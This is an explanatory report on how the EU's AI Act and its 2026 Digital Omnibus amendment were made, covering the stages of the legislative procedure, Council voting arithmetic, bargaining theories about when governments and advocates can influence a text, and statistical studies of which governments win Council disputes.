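# When governments and advocates can influence binding AI rules in the EU and in federal systems

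## How EU rules on AI are made, and who decides at each stage

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It is a regulation, which means it applies directly in all 27 member states, and it has been in force since 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for uses that lawmakers consider high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. It also places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform many kinds of task. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

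The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the EU's rules on AI. The Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit, and the directly elected European Parliament then changed the proposal and had to agree on one text. Supervision now falls partly to national authorities and partly to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. Political scientists call this multilevel governance, in which regions, states and the EU share rule-making and none decides alone. Each participant can change a given part of a rule only during a limited window, and these windows open and close at different times for different participants.

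Discussions of lobbying often confuse access, influence and bargaining success. A company has access when officials meet it or read its paper, and influence when the text changes because of what it told them. It has what researchers call bargaining success when the final text is close to its position. This can happen without any influence, as when a small government wants what most others want and its officials never speak. Access is fairly easy to document. Influence is the hardest to establish because it requires judging what the text would otherwise have looked like.

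### The proposal and the eight weeks after it

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The Council, Parliament or a citizens' initiative may ask for a proposal, and the Commission must explain its decision, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. National leaders used this early route in October 2020, when they invited the Commission to provide a clear and objective definition of high-risk AI systems, according to the Council's *Timeline*.

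*On the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (EUR-Lex, 2016), a treaty protocol, requires the Commission to consult widely before it proposes a law, except in cases of exceptional urgency, and to take regional and local circumstances into account where appropriate. Commission staff also write an impact assessment, a study that compares policy options and their likely costs. At this stage Commission officials draft the law, and nobody outside the Commission votes. Outsiders can read the consultation questions, and later the impact assessment, but not the successive drafts. The content of the law is still undecided, as is whether there will be one.

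The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models; the Council and Parliament added one later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The proposal went to the Council, the Parliament and the national parliaments. Two advisory bodies also gave non-binding opinions. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, gave its opinion in September 2021, according to EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*. The Committee of the Regions, the assembly of regional and local authorities, gave its opinion in December.

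National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft EU law. During that time the Council and the European Parliament may not reach agreement on it, except in urgent cases. National parliaments can object only on the ground of subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where it can achieve an aim better than its member states can. They cannot use this procedure to object that a duty on AI developers is badly designed.

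Each national parliament has two votes, for a total of 54. If objections reach 18 votes, the Commission must review the proposal and may keep, change or withdraw it (the "yellow card"). If they reach 28 votes and the Commission keeps its proposal, either 55% of the Council's members or a majority of the votes cast in Parliament can end the legislative procedure (the "orange card"). These cards have had little effect in practice. The European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism* lists three yellow cards, in 2012, 2013 and 2016, and no orange card. The Commission withdrew the 2012 proposal, on the right to take collective action, because it expected too little political support, and kept the other two. The European Parliament (2025) counts 577 subsidiarity opinions from national parliaments since 2009.

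Regional parliaments depend on national parliaments, which consult them "where appropriate". After a law is adopted, the Committee of the Regions can also challenge it in court on subsidiarity grounds, if the treaties required the EU to consult the Committee on that law.

### How the Council reaches its position

The Council starts reading a proposal before the eight weeks have passed. Its first recorded discussion of the AI Act took place on 23 April 2021, within days of the proposal. A working party of national experts goes through the text article by article, and Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, takes up whatever is too political for the experts. The Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council for six months, writes successive compromise texts until enough governments can accept the result. While the Council worked out its position on the AI Act,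 the Presidency passed from Portugal to Slovenia, France and finally Czechia.

Formal voting comes late, when a text reaches the ministers. Only they can vote, according to the Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?*. Working parties do not vote, and ambassadors in Coreper only indicate how their ministers will vote, which helps the Presidency judge whether a text is ready. EU Monitor's *Permanent Representatives Committee (PRC)* notes that ministers can reopen anything Coreper has agreed, but in practice Coreper settles most decisions. A government that wants different wording therefore does better to have its expert propose it in the working party than to have its minister raise it months later.

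Member states agree on a Council position among themselves before they negotiate with Parliament. The Council calls this text a general approach or a negotiating mandate. It adopted its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, more than nineteen months after the proposal, but took less than four months for the 2026 amendment. Its position on the AI Act already contained new provisions on general-purpose AI.

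Governments negotiate this text knowing what a formal vote would require. The usual threshold is a qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) that together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority needs at least four states representing more than 35% of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*.

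The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets the populations used for votes in 2026. The total is 452,162,974, which puts the 65% threshold at 293,905,933. If Germany (83.5 million), France (68.6 million) and Italy (59.6 million) voted against a text and the other 24 states voted for it, the opponents would represent 211.8 million people, or 46.8% of the Union, and the supporters 240.4 million, which is below the threshold. The text would still pass, because a blocking minority needs at least four states. If Malta, with 574,250 inhabitants, joined the opponents, the text would fail.

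Small states can also block a Council vote together. The thirteen least populous members, from Bulgaria down to Malta, have 9.6% of the EU's inhabitants. If all thirteen vote against or abstain, only fourteen states are left to vote in favour, one short of the fifteen required.

Outsiders see little of this stage. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found in an inquiry opened in 2017 that the Council did not systematically record which governments took which positions in its preparatory bodies, and that it automatically restricted working documents. She called this maladministration. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, reports that the Council committed in 2020 to publishing its negotiating mandates. The Council also publishes how each state voted when it adopts a law, but by then the text can no longer change.

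### Parliament's position and the trilogue

In Parliament, a committee drafts the position. One of its members, the rapporteur, writes the report and later leads the negotiations, while the other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the proposal. Two committees shared responsibility for the AI Act, with Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, as rapporteur for the internal market committee and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as rapporteur for the civil liberties committee (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence act*). Committees normally meet in public, and Parliament publishes its negotiating mandates and the names of its main negotiators.

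A committee's report can serve as the negotiating mandate unless a tenth of members, a political group of that size or a committee that gave an opinion on the file asks for a plenary vote. Committees adopted 187 such mandates between 2019 and 2024, by Del Monte's figures. Members challenged 20 and lost every time, so on those files the committee vote was effectively the last chance to change Parliament's position. For the AI Act, the full Parliament voted on the amendments themselves, adopting them on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The adopted text set out a layered approach to general-purpose AI, including foundation models (the term then used for large models that others build on), and proposed an AI Office.

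Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, they negotiate the final text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues, which the treaties do not mention. The Council Presidency speaks for all 27 governments, and the rapporteur leads Parliament's team. The negotiators work from a "four-column document" with one column for each institution's version and a fourth for the compromise, which they revise as they go. Political meetings settle the main disputes. Staff meet separately on technical points, and Parliament officials hold further bilateral talks at both levels. The boundary between technical and political issues is not sharp, so a definition or threshold that matters to a government or advocate can end up on a technical agenda.

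Parliament completed 415 files under the ordinary legislative procedure between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 118 needed no trilogue. Del Monte counts 973 trilogue meetings over the term, or roughly three for each of the other files. Negotiators on the AI Act met in June, July, September, October and December 2023 and reached a provisional agreement on 9 December, after three days of talks.

The Commission has no vote in trilogue and is supposed to help Parliament and the Council find a compromise. But one expert whom Del Monte cites argues that it often defends its own draft like a committed negotiator, and in exceptional cases it can withdraw the proposal.

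Transparency is weakest in trilogues, where Parliament's and the Council's texts are merged into one. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled in *De Capitani v European Parliament* that the institutions may refuse access to documents from an ongoing trilogue only case by case and with reasons. The Ombudsman has since stressed that timing is crucial, because a four-column table released after the deal is no use to someone who wanted to influence it. Her later inquiry, opened in October 2023, concluded that the Council and the Commission still apply the exceptions to public access too broadly. Organisations outside the negotiations mostly rely on what participants choose to tell them.

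### The formal votes

Parliament and the Council must formally adopt a provisional agreement before it can become law. According to a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank on data policy, Coreper approved the final text of the AI Act on 2 February 2024, and the two parliamentary committees followed on 13 February. The full Parliament adopted it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 21 May.

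Members of Parliament can still legally table amendments at this stage, but they rarely try to change much because any amendment that passed would force a new negotiation with the Council. The General Court has observed that most trilogue agreements become law without substantial change. If the institutions don't agree at first reading, the file goes to a second reading, where Parliament needs the votes of 361 of its 720 members, rather than a simple majority of those voting, to amend or reject the Council's text. Each institution has three months, which can be extended by one. A conciliation committee is the last resort. In the 2019–2024 term, 86% of files ended at first reading and the rest ended early in the second. Conciliation had already fallen out of use.

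The time it takes to pass EU laws varies widely. Files that finished at first reading between July 2019 and December 2022 took 13 months on average, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024). The AI Act took 37 months from the proposal to the Council's final vote. Its 2026 amendment took just over seven months, although negotiators failed to agree in April and reached a deal only in May, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports.

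### What remains to decide after adoption

After a law is adopted, drafting returns to the Commission. It can adopt implementing acts, which are binding, set uniform conditions for applying the law, and are voted on by a committee of member states. It can also adopt delegated acts, which amend or supplement non-essential parts of the law and which Parliament or the Council can veto. The Commission issues guidelines on how it interprets the law, including some on the AI Act's prohibited practices. The 2026 amendment also lets it use implementing acts to limit the AI Act's application where law on products such as medical devices or toys already has similar AI requirements.

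The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it and places it on the market, to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can update the criteria by delegated act, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains.

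These duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, though much of what they require is still undecided. A developer has to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the Act does not specify how many tests are enough, who should run them or how much remaining risk is acceptable. Lawmakers left those details to instruments that are easier to revise. The first is the 2025 Code of Practice, which developers may use to show compliance until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. Complying with a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the developer meets the duties it covers, whereas following the Code does not. A developer that uses neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

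Missing technical detail can delay when a duty begins. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The delay was one of the stated reasons for the 2026 amendment, which postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

Some of the remaining questions are settled during enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and order a model off the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with developers as the tool of first choice. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and Mätzler's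 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* interprets them as evidence of what the Office expects from developers. Few of these dialogues and requests are public, but outside groups have one formal role, in the Act's Advisory Forum, which elected one co-chair from civil society and one from business in November 2026 (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

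### Dates of the AI Act, April 2021 to December 2026

Most dates for the original Act come from the Council of the EU's timeline and EUR-Lex's procedure file, which differ by a day on the proposal; EUR-Lex dates it 22 April. Most dates for the amendment come from Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

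| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 22 September 2021 | The Economic and Social Committee gives its opinion |
| 2 December 2021 | The Committee of the Regions gives its opinion |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| June to December 2023 | Trilogue meetings |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and the Council reach a provisional agreement |
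| 24 January 2024 | The Commission establishes the AI Office |
| 2 February 2024 | Coreper approves the final text |
| 13 February 2024 | Parliament's lead committees approve the final text |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament adopts the Act |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopts the Act |
| 13 June 2024 | The two presidents sign the Act |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication in the Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
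| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions begin to apply |
| 10 July 2025 | Publication of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council adopts its negotiating mandate on the amendment |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the amendment |
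| April 2026 | Negotiators fail to agree |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council reach a provisional agreement on the amendment |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts the amendment |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts the amendment |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin |
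| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material begins to apply |

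## What theories of bargaining predict about acting early or late

Governments, companies and safety organisations can press for a different AI rule at several of these stages. Bargaining theorists try to work out at which stage the same argument or threat would change the result most. Their models leave out much of what happens in Brussels and sometimes contradict one another, but readers can check each model's stated assumptions against real cases.

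### Nine governments and one rule

The simplest model places every possible rule on a line. Suppose nine governments with one vote each must decide how strict a law should be. Their preferred levels of strictness, or ideal points, are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. Six must agree, and each government votes for whichever outcome is nearer its ideal point.

How governments vote depends on the reversion point, the rule that applies if they fail to agree. Suppose there is no law yet, so the reversion point is 0. The government at 40 will vote for a proposal of 70, because 70 is 30 points from its ideal and no law is 40 points away. It will vote against 85, which is 45 points away. Likewise, every government accepts any proposal below twice its ideal. A strict proposal needs the votes of the six governments from 40 to 90, and the one at 40 is the hardest to win, so any proposal below 80 passes.

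That leaves a lot of room for whoever writes the proposal. With the same nine governments, a Commission that wants 90 can propose 79 and get it, while one that wants 50 can get 50. Political scientists call this agenda-setting power, and it lasts only as long as the others can't easily amend the text. If any six governments could amend it, the six from 10 to 60 would replace 79 with something at or below 60.

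EU procedure has often made proposals harder to amend than to accept. In *The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, Tsebelis analysed the now-abolished cooperation procedure. Once the Commission had endorsed Parliament's proposals, the Council could accept them by qualified majority but change them only by unanimity. With nine governments and the same rule, the government at 90 could veto any attempt to lower 79. König, Lindberg and colleagues (2007) point out that a similar advantage can arise at the end of the process. Parliament and the Council must accept or reject a conciliation committee's joint text without changing it, which gives the committee's members agenda-setting power. Trilogue negotiators now have much the same advantage, because Parliament and the Council rarely amend their deals.

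The theory predicts that influencing whoever drafts a law matters more than influencing those who vote on it. That favours acting in the months before a proposal and, later, focusing on the small group that negotiates in trilogue. *Choosing an Influential Agenda Setter*, by Crombez, Huysmans and Van Gestel, places the first opportunity even earlier, when the Commission is chosen. In its model, governments and Parliament make that choice with future policies in mind, though they don't know exactly what those policies will lead to.

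The weakest premise of these models is that everyone knows who can amend what at the last step. Koenig and Poeter (2001) reviewed several models of the cooperation procedure and found that they disagreed about Parliament's power. Tsebelis credited Parliament with setting the agenda. Moser thought it could at best force the Commission to choose something that every government preferred to the status quo, and Crombez emphasised its veto. If specialists disagree this much about a written procedure, the models are an unreliable guide to trilogues, which have few written rules.

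### Late threats and deadlines

Suppose the government at 40 changes its ideal to 30 before anyone writes the proposal. Now only five governments have ideals of 50 or more, so the sixth vote must come from a government at 30, which accepts nothing above 60. The strictest law that can pass falls from 80 to 60, but this matters only if the proposer wanted more than 60.

Suppose instead that the negotiators have already settled on 55 when the government at 40 reconsiders. The table below shows how far each government is from that text and from two possible reversion points.

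| Government's ideal | Distance from the text at 55 | Distance from no law (0) | Distance from an existing law at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 70 |
| 20 | 35 | 20 | 60 |
| 30 | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| 40 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| 60 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| 70 | 15 | 70 | 10 |
| 80 | 25 | 80 | 0 |
| 90 | 35 | 90 | 10 |

If the alternative is no law, the seven governments at 30 or above prefer a text at 55. If one of them defects, the text still passes with six votes, so the others have no reason to offer the defector anything. If two defect, the text fails with only five votes, so a pair of governments can demand concessions that neither could get alone. In the Council, Germany, France and Italy are in the same position as the single defector unless a fourth state joins them.

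A text at 79 would be far more vulnerable to a late threat. It has exactly six supporters, and the government at 40 is almost indifferent between the text, which is 39 points away, and no law, which is 40 points away. That government can threaten to vote against the text with very little to lose, and the five stricter governments would rather accept a cut to 60 than have no law. A late threat works when the text has no votes to spare and the government making the threat would lose little by carrying it out.

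Deadlines matter for the second of these reasons. Until the deadline, a government that dislikes an offer can wait for a better one. At the deadline, it has to choose between the offer and the reversion point. If the offer is 55 and the alternative is no law, failing to agree would leave the government at 90 worse off by 55 points and the government at 30 worse off by only 5. The strict governments need the deal more, so they face more pressure to concede.

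An existing law at 80 reverses this. The governments at 70, 80 and 90 prefer the old law to 55, so only the six from 10 to 60 want the change. If any of them drops out, the old law stays. The government at 60 has the least to gain of the six, so it can hold out for a smaller cut. The original nine will accept a cut to just above 40 at most, because a law at 40 would be as far from the government at 60 as the old law is. The negotiators who amended the AI Act in 2026 faced this kind of reversion point, since the high-risk rules would have applied from August without a deal.

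These predictions assume that everyone agrees on what happens if talks fail. In practice, negotiators argue about that. Some may expect an extension, lax enforcement of the old rule, or a second attempt a few months later. Any of these expectations puts them under less pressure from the deadline. The model also has only one dimension, whereas governments can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another.

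### Governments tied by politics at home

One reason a government might move from 40 to 30 before the talks is that its parliament forces it to. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiators as playing at two tables, one with other governments and one with their own parliament, parties, ministries and interest groups. Any deal has to get through at home, whether by a formal vote or because groups whose cooperation the government needs go along with it. A country's "win-set" is Putnam's term for the set of deals that would get through at home.

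Two sides can agree only if their win-sets, the deals each could get approved at home, overlap, so large win-sets make agreement likelier. But a negotiator known to have a large win-set is easier to press for concessions, while one with a small win-set can truthfully say that the legislature would never accept more. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. If a country replaces a simple majority requirement at home with a stricter one, the possible deals shift in its favour. If it then requires unanimity, there may be no deal left that both sides can approve.

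The theory implies that a domestic constraint has to be in place and visible before the other negotiators settle on a text. A government that discovers its parliament's objections after the deal is in the position of the lone defector above, or a worse one, because its partners now doubt its word. Putnam calls a failure to deliver what one promised in good faith "involuntary defection", and partners who fear it will ask for more in return. Ideally, a negotiator persuades the others that this deal will certainly pass at home and that a slightly worse one will not. President Carter did this before the 1978 Bonn summit, when he convinced the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that the US could not free its oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981.

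Binding a negotiator early can also rule out an agreement that would have won approval at home. Putnam imagines a country choosing between two agreements, A and B, and no agreement. If 45% of voters accept only A, 45% accept only B, and 10% accept either, both agreements would win 55% at home, so the negotiator can take whichever one the other side offers. A parliament that instructs its minister to accept only A rules out B, which it would also have approved.

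Putnam's theory fits EU lawmaking less well because he had in mind treaties and summits, where each side must consent. Among nine governments that need only six votes, the government at 40 gains by moving to 30 but gains nothing more by moving to 20, because the government already at 30 then supplies the sixth vote. Under unanimity, the most reluctant government sets the limit, which is 20 in the example, and each further move down by that government lowers the limit again. A national parliament's mandate should therefore carry more weight in a treaty negotiation than in a vote on an AI regulation.

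Later theorists found further limits. According to Koenig and Slapin (2004), Milner and Rosendorff conclude that a hawkish legislature helps its government only while the two are not too far apart. Beyond that point, the result follows the legislature's wishes rather than the government's. In Pahre's version, the effect depends on who controls the reversion point (the outcome if talks fail), and the government gains if it controls that point itself. A domestic constraint also can't change the other side's offer if that side misreads it, and Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics.

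### Why the first text is hard to undo

If governments fail to agree on a new law, there is usually no common rule, but if they fail to agree on changing an existing law, the old rule stays. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf 1988) builds a theory of European integration on this difference, drawing on Scharpf's earlier studies of federal and state governments in West Germany. The trap arises when member governments make the central decisions themselves and must decide unanimously, in practice if not in law. A policy then survives as long as one government prefers it to the alternatives, even if circumstances have changed and the policy works badly by its original standards.

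Scharpf's main European case is farm policy. Germany accepted the Common Agricultural Policy in exchange for a common market for its industrial goods, and insisted on high prices to protect its own farmers. Like everyone else, it underestimated how much surplus food those prices would encourage and how much the subsidies would cost. By the time it found out, the unanimity rule protected the arrangement. In German regional policy, the state governments treated their existing share of federal money as the least they would accept, so when industrial areas began to decline, the federal government had to add new money for them instead of redirecting existing funds.

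The example of the nine governments gives a rough idea of how strong the trap is. Suppose they have adopted a law at 50, and new risks then lead all nine to want stricter rules by the same amount. If each moves up by 10 points, only five want a stricter law, and nothing changes. If each moves up by 20, six do, which is enough to raise it. Under unanimity, the law would stay at 50 until every government had moved by more than 40 points.

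So the theory predicts a large advantage for acting before the first text is final, and gives reason to doubt that lawmakers can repair a bad clause at the next review. Scharpf notes that common rules may also bar member governments from dealing with a problem themselves, even where they can't agree on a joint solution. The exceptions he gives are governments that could plausibly threaten to leave the Community. Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher both won significant policy changes that way.

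Unanimity is the premise that fits AI law least well, because the Council decides on such law by qualified majority. In 1988, Scharpf expected majority voting to make little practical difference, because governments would go on protecting one another's vetoes. That expectation makes the theory harder to refute than it should be. In *The Joint‐Decision Trap Revisited* (2006), he still considered the analysis basically valid, though simplified, and added that it needs a counterpart for the European Central Bank and the EU's Court of Justice, which make policy without waiting for governments to agree. The AI Act was first amended just under two years after it entered into force, so the joint-decision trap is at least not absolute.

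### Having a solution ready

Member states also start with different national rules and administrative capacity. A government whose national rule becomes the model for an EU law has little to change afterwards, while the others must rewrite their laws, retrain their inspectors and face complaints from their companies. Governments therefore try to "upload" their own policies to the EU level to avoid "downloading" somebody else's. Those with strict national rules and capable ministries tend to push proposals forward. Others try to delay or weaken them, and a third group takes no fixed side and bargains with both.

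A pace-setter has to act before the proposal, while officials are still looking for a template. Foot-draggers can wait because they want delay. Boerzel (2003), in *Shaping and Taking EU Policies*, puts most weight on administrative capacity, meaning resources, the level of corruption and how far responsibility is split between bodies. This weakens the simple version of the theory, in which the burden of adapting explains who acts. A government may have every reason to get its own rule adopted by the EU but lack the staff to do it. It also needs something to offer. No member state had a general AI law when the Commission made its proposal in 2021, so governments could offer mostly strategies, expert reports and drafts.

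The American political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments take up an issue. In a 1980s book based largely on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, he described three largely separate streams. Officials notice problems through statistics, accidents or complaints. Specialists work out solutions, often years before anyone asks for them. Politics changes with elections, new ministers and shifts in public mood. A policy window opens when the three streams coincide, and it may soon close. Some windows open on schedule, such as when a law is due for renewal, while others follow a disaster.

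Kingdon's window is a looser idea than the procedural one, in which the treaties settle who may still change what. His depends on attention, and a proposal can be legally open to amendment for months while nobody with power cares about it. Unlike the bargaining theorists, he advises advocates to prepare a solution long before the window opens, because there will be no time to invent one afterwards. An organisation that has already drafted a clause on testing AI models can offer it the week after an incident, when one with only a general concern would probably still be explaining the problem.

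A window is easy to identify once a law has passed but hard to predict, because Kingdon does not specify how much public concern or political change is enough to open one. The three streams may also not be separate, since people who already have a solution look for problems to attach it to. The theory also does not explain who wins once the window is open. Predicting that requires going back to votes and reversion points.

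### When early involvement makes opposition worse

Governments often invite interest groups to help draft a law in the hope that they will support it later. Boerner (2005), in *Having Everyone in the Boat May Sink it*, shows with a formal model that this can backfire. In the model, the government first chooses a policy and then decides how much money and effort to spend on carrying it out. Two lobbies want opposite policies. If the government invites them into the first stage, they compete for influence and the policy ends up halfway between their positions. If it leaves them out, it chooses its own preferred policy, which lies between theirs but usually nearer to one. In the second stage both lobbies press the government for more or less implementation, depending on how much they like the policy and how much they would lose if resources were diverted from existing programmes.

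The result depends on how much each lobby values a compromise. Give a lobby's own ideal policy a value of 1 and its opponent's a value of 0. Extreme lobbies, in Boerner's sense, value the halfway point at less than one half. Suppose each values it at 0.25 and would lose 0.3 through the diversion of resources. Both are then mildly against implementing a compromise, at minus 0.05. Now suppose the government had instead excluded them and chosen a policy a quarter of the way from the first lobby's ideal to the second's. If a policy's value to a lobby is the square of its distance from the opponent's ideal, the first lobby values this policy at about 0.56 and the second at about 0.06. After the same loss of 0.3, the first is clearly in favour, at about 0.26, and the second clearly against, at about minus 0.24, so the balance is slightly positive. Boerner concludes that one strong supporter and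 one opponent can be better than "two lukewarm defenders".

Moderate lobbies value the halfway point at more than one half, so the compromise raises their combined interest in implementation. Boerner concludes that involving them early then improves implementation, but her proof is less tight here than in the extreme case. The government's own citizens like the compromise less than the policy the government would have chosen, which reduces implementation. Whether implementation improves overall depends on which effect is larger.

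Boerner acknowledges that her model depends on the government having to accept some compromise between the lobbies once it has invited them. If it could listen and then do as it pleased, inviting them would be no different from excluding them. The Commission is largely free to do this in an ordinary consultation, so the model applies better where officials ask the affected parties to negotiate the text themselves. The model also assumes that lobbies tell the government nothing new, although Boerner recognises that supplying information is one of the main things real lobbies do. For example, an AI company that knows which safety tests are feasible may improve a draft even if it dislikes the result. She also warns that groups officially shut out may turn to less visible channels.

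### Three predictions to test

The theories yield at least three predictions that votes, drafts and the behaviour of interest groups could contradict.

1. After negotiators have settled on a text, a single government will win changes only if the text has almost no votes to spare. The same government can move the text further if it changes position before the proposal, provided its vote is one that the proposer needs. A lone government that wins a major concession on a text with a comfortable majority would count against this.

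2. As a deadline approaches, the larger concessions will come from whoever would lose more if the talks failed. Advantage should therefore change sides when the reversion point changes, for instance from no law to a strict law already in force. The prediction fails if the same governments do equally well in both situations.

3. Interest groups with sharply opposed aims will resist a rule more after helping to draft a compromise than after receiving a finished text, while groups with moderate aims will resist it less. This is the hardest to test, because officials choose whom to invite, and they may invite the groups from which they already expect trouble.

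Quantitative researchers have tested parts of the first two on hundreds of Council decisions, and others have asked lobbyists directly when they act.

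## Statistical studies of which governments get their way

Most of the statistical evidence on which governments get their way in the Council comes from one research project, Decision-making in the European Union (DEU). Its researchers interviewed diplomats and officials who had taken part in the negotiations, because the Council seldom publishes governments' initial positions and voting records are of little use when governments rarely vote against a text in public.

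### Measuring success from 0 to 100

For each controversial issue in a proposal, the interviewees identify the two most extreme positions anyone took, which are scored 0 and 100. They place the governments, the Commission, Parliament and the outcome on this scale according to how far apart the positions are politically. The distance between a government's position and the outcome measures that government's bargaining success. Interviewees also rate how much each government cared about the issue, which researchers call salience. A salience score of 50 means a government would argue for its position but not use its power to get it.

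The first version of the data covers 162 issues in 66 proposals from around 2000. The third version combines three rounds of collection and covers 363 issues in 141 proposals from 1999 to 2019 (Arregui and Perarnaud, *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union*, 2021). It draws on 494 interviews (Bicchi and Arregui, *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU*, 2025). The latest version, *DEU IV* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2026), adds 113 issues from 2019 to 2024 but concentrates on the party groups in Parliament, so the third version remains the better one for comparing governments.

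Golub (2012), in *How the European Union does not work*, examines a dispute over whether jars of honey sold in the EU must show where the honey came from. Some northern governments wanted no compulsory label, scored as 0, and the southern ones wanted the label to name the region, scored as 100. The final law, scored as 80, required labels to name the country of origin for honey from outside the EU, set special rules for blends and let producers mention the region under certain conditions.

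| Governments | Position | Salience | Distance from 80 | Distance × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Austria | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Belgium | 70 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Luxembourg | 55 | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| Ireland | 40 | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Denmark, Finland, Germany, Sweden | 20 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Netherlands, United Kingdom | 0 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 |

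Golub multiplies distance by salience, which is how much a government cares about an issue. By distance alone, Germany did three times as badly as Portugal on honey. But Portugal cared a great deal about honey and Germany hardly cared, so Portugal lost more on Golub's measure.

The average position of the fifteen governments was 55. Weighting each position by how much the government cared about the issue (its salience) raises the average to about 73, much closer to the actual outcome of 80. Evidently, the governments that cared most pulled the result towards their own positions. Austria got exactly what it wanted while caring very little, and we can't tell from these numbers whether its officials ever spoke.

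### Large and small states

Arregui and Thomson (2009), in *States' bargaining success in the European Union*, compared outcomes with governments' positions on a wide range of disputes from before and after the EU's 2004 enlargement. Some governments did much better than others on any single issue, but the differences largely cancelled out over many issues, and they found no clear winners or losers. Lundgren, Bailer and colleagues (2019), in *Bargaining success in the reform of the Eurozone*, reached the same conclusion using separate data on the reforms of 2010 to 2015, which many people believe Germany dominated.

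Golub thinks the even result comes partly from the statistical method. Arregui and Thomson calculated each country's average distance with a margin of error, and treated countries as equally successful where the margins overlapped. But margins can overlap even when one country does slightly better than another on almost every issue. Golub therefore compared countries in pairs, issue by issue, using salience-weighted distances for the 162 issues in the first version of the data. In 44 comparisons between a large state (France, Germany, Italy or the United Kingdom) and a smaller one, the large state never did significantly better. The small state did significantly better in seven, or in fourteen when he used estimates for missing positions. France did worst, behind Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Ireland.

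The finding that large states have no advantage is more secure than the finding that small ones do. Multiplying distance by salience assigns a larger loss to governments that care more about an issue, even when the outcome is equally far from their positions. Two governments that both end up 25 points from the outcome have losses of 1,000 and 1,875 if their saliences are 40 and 75. That gap of 875 is close to the average gap between Finland and France, which was 893. Golub also regrets that interviewees never ranked the issues against one another, so a salience of 80 on one file may not equal 80 on the next. His data are limited to about three years in a Union of fifteen members.

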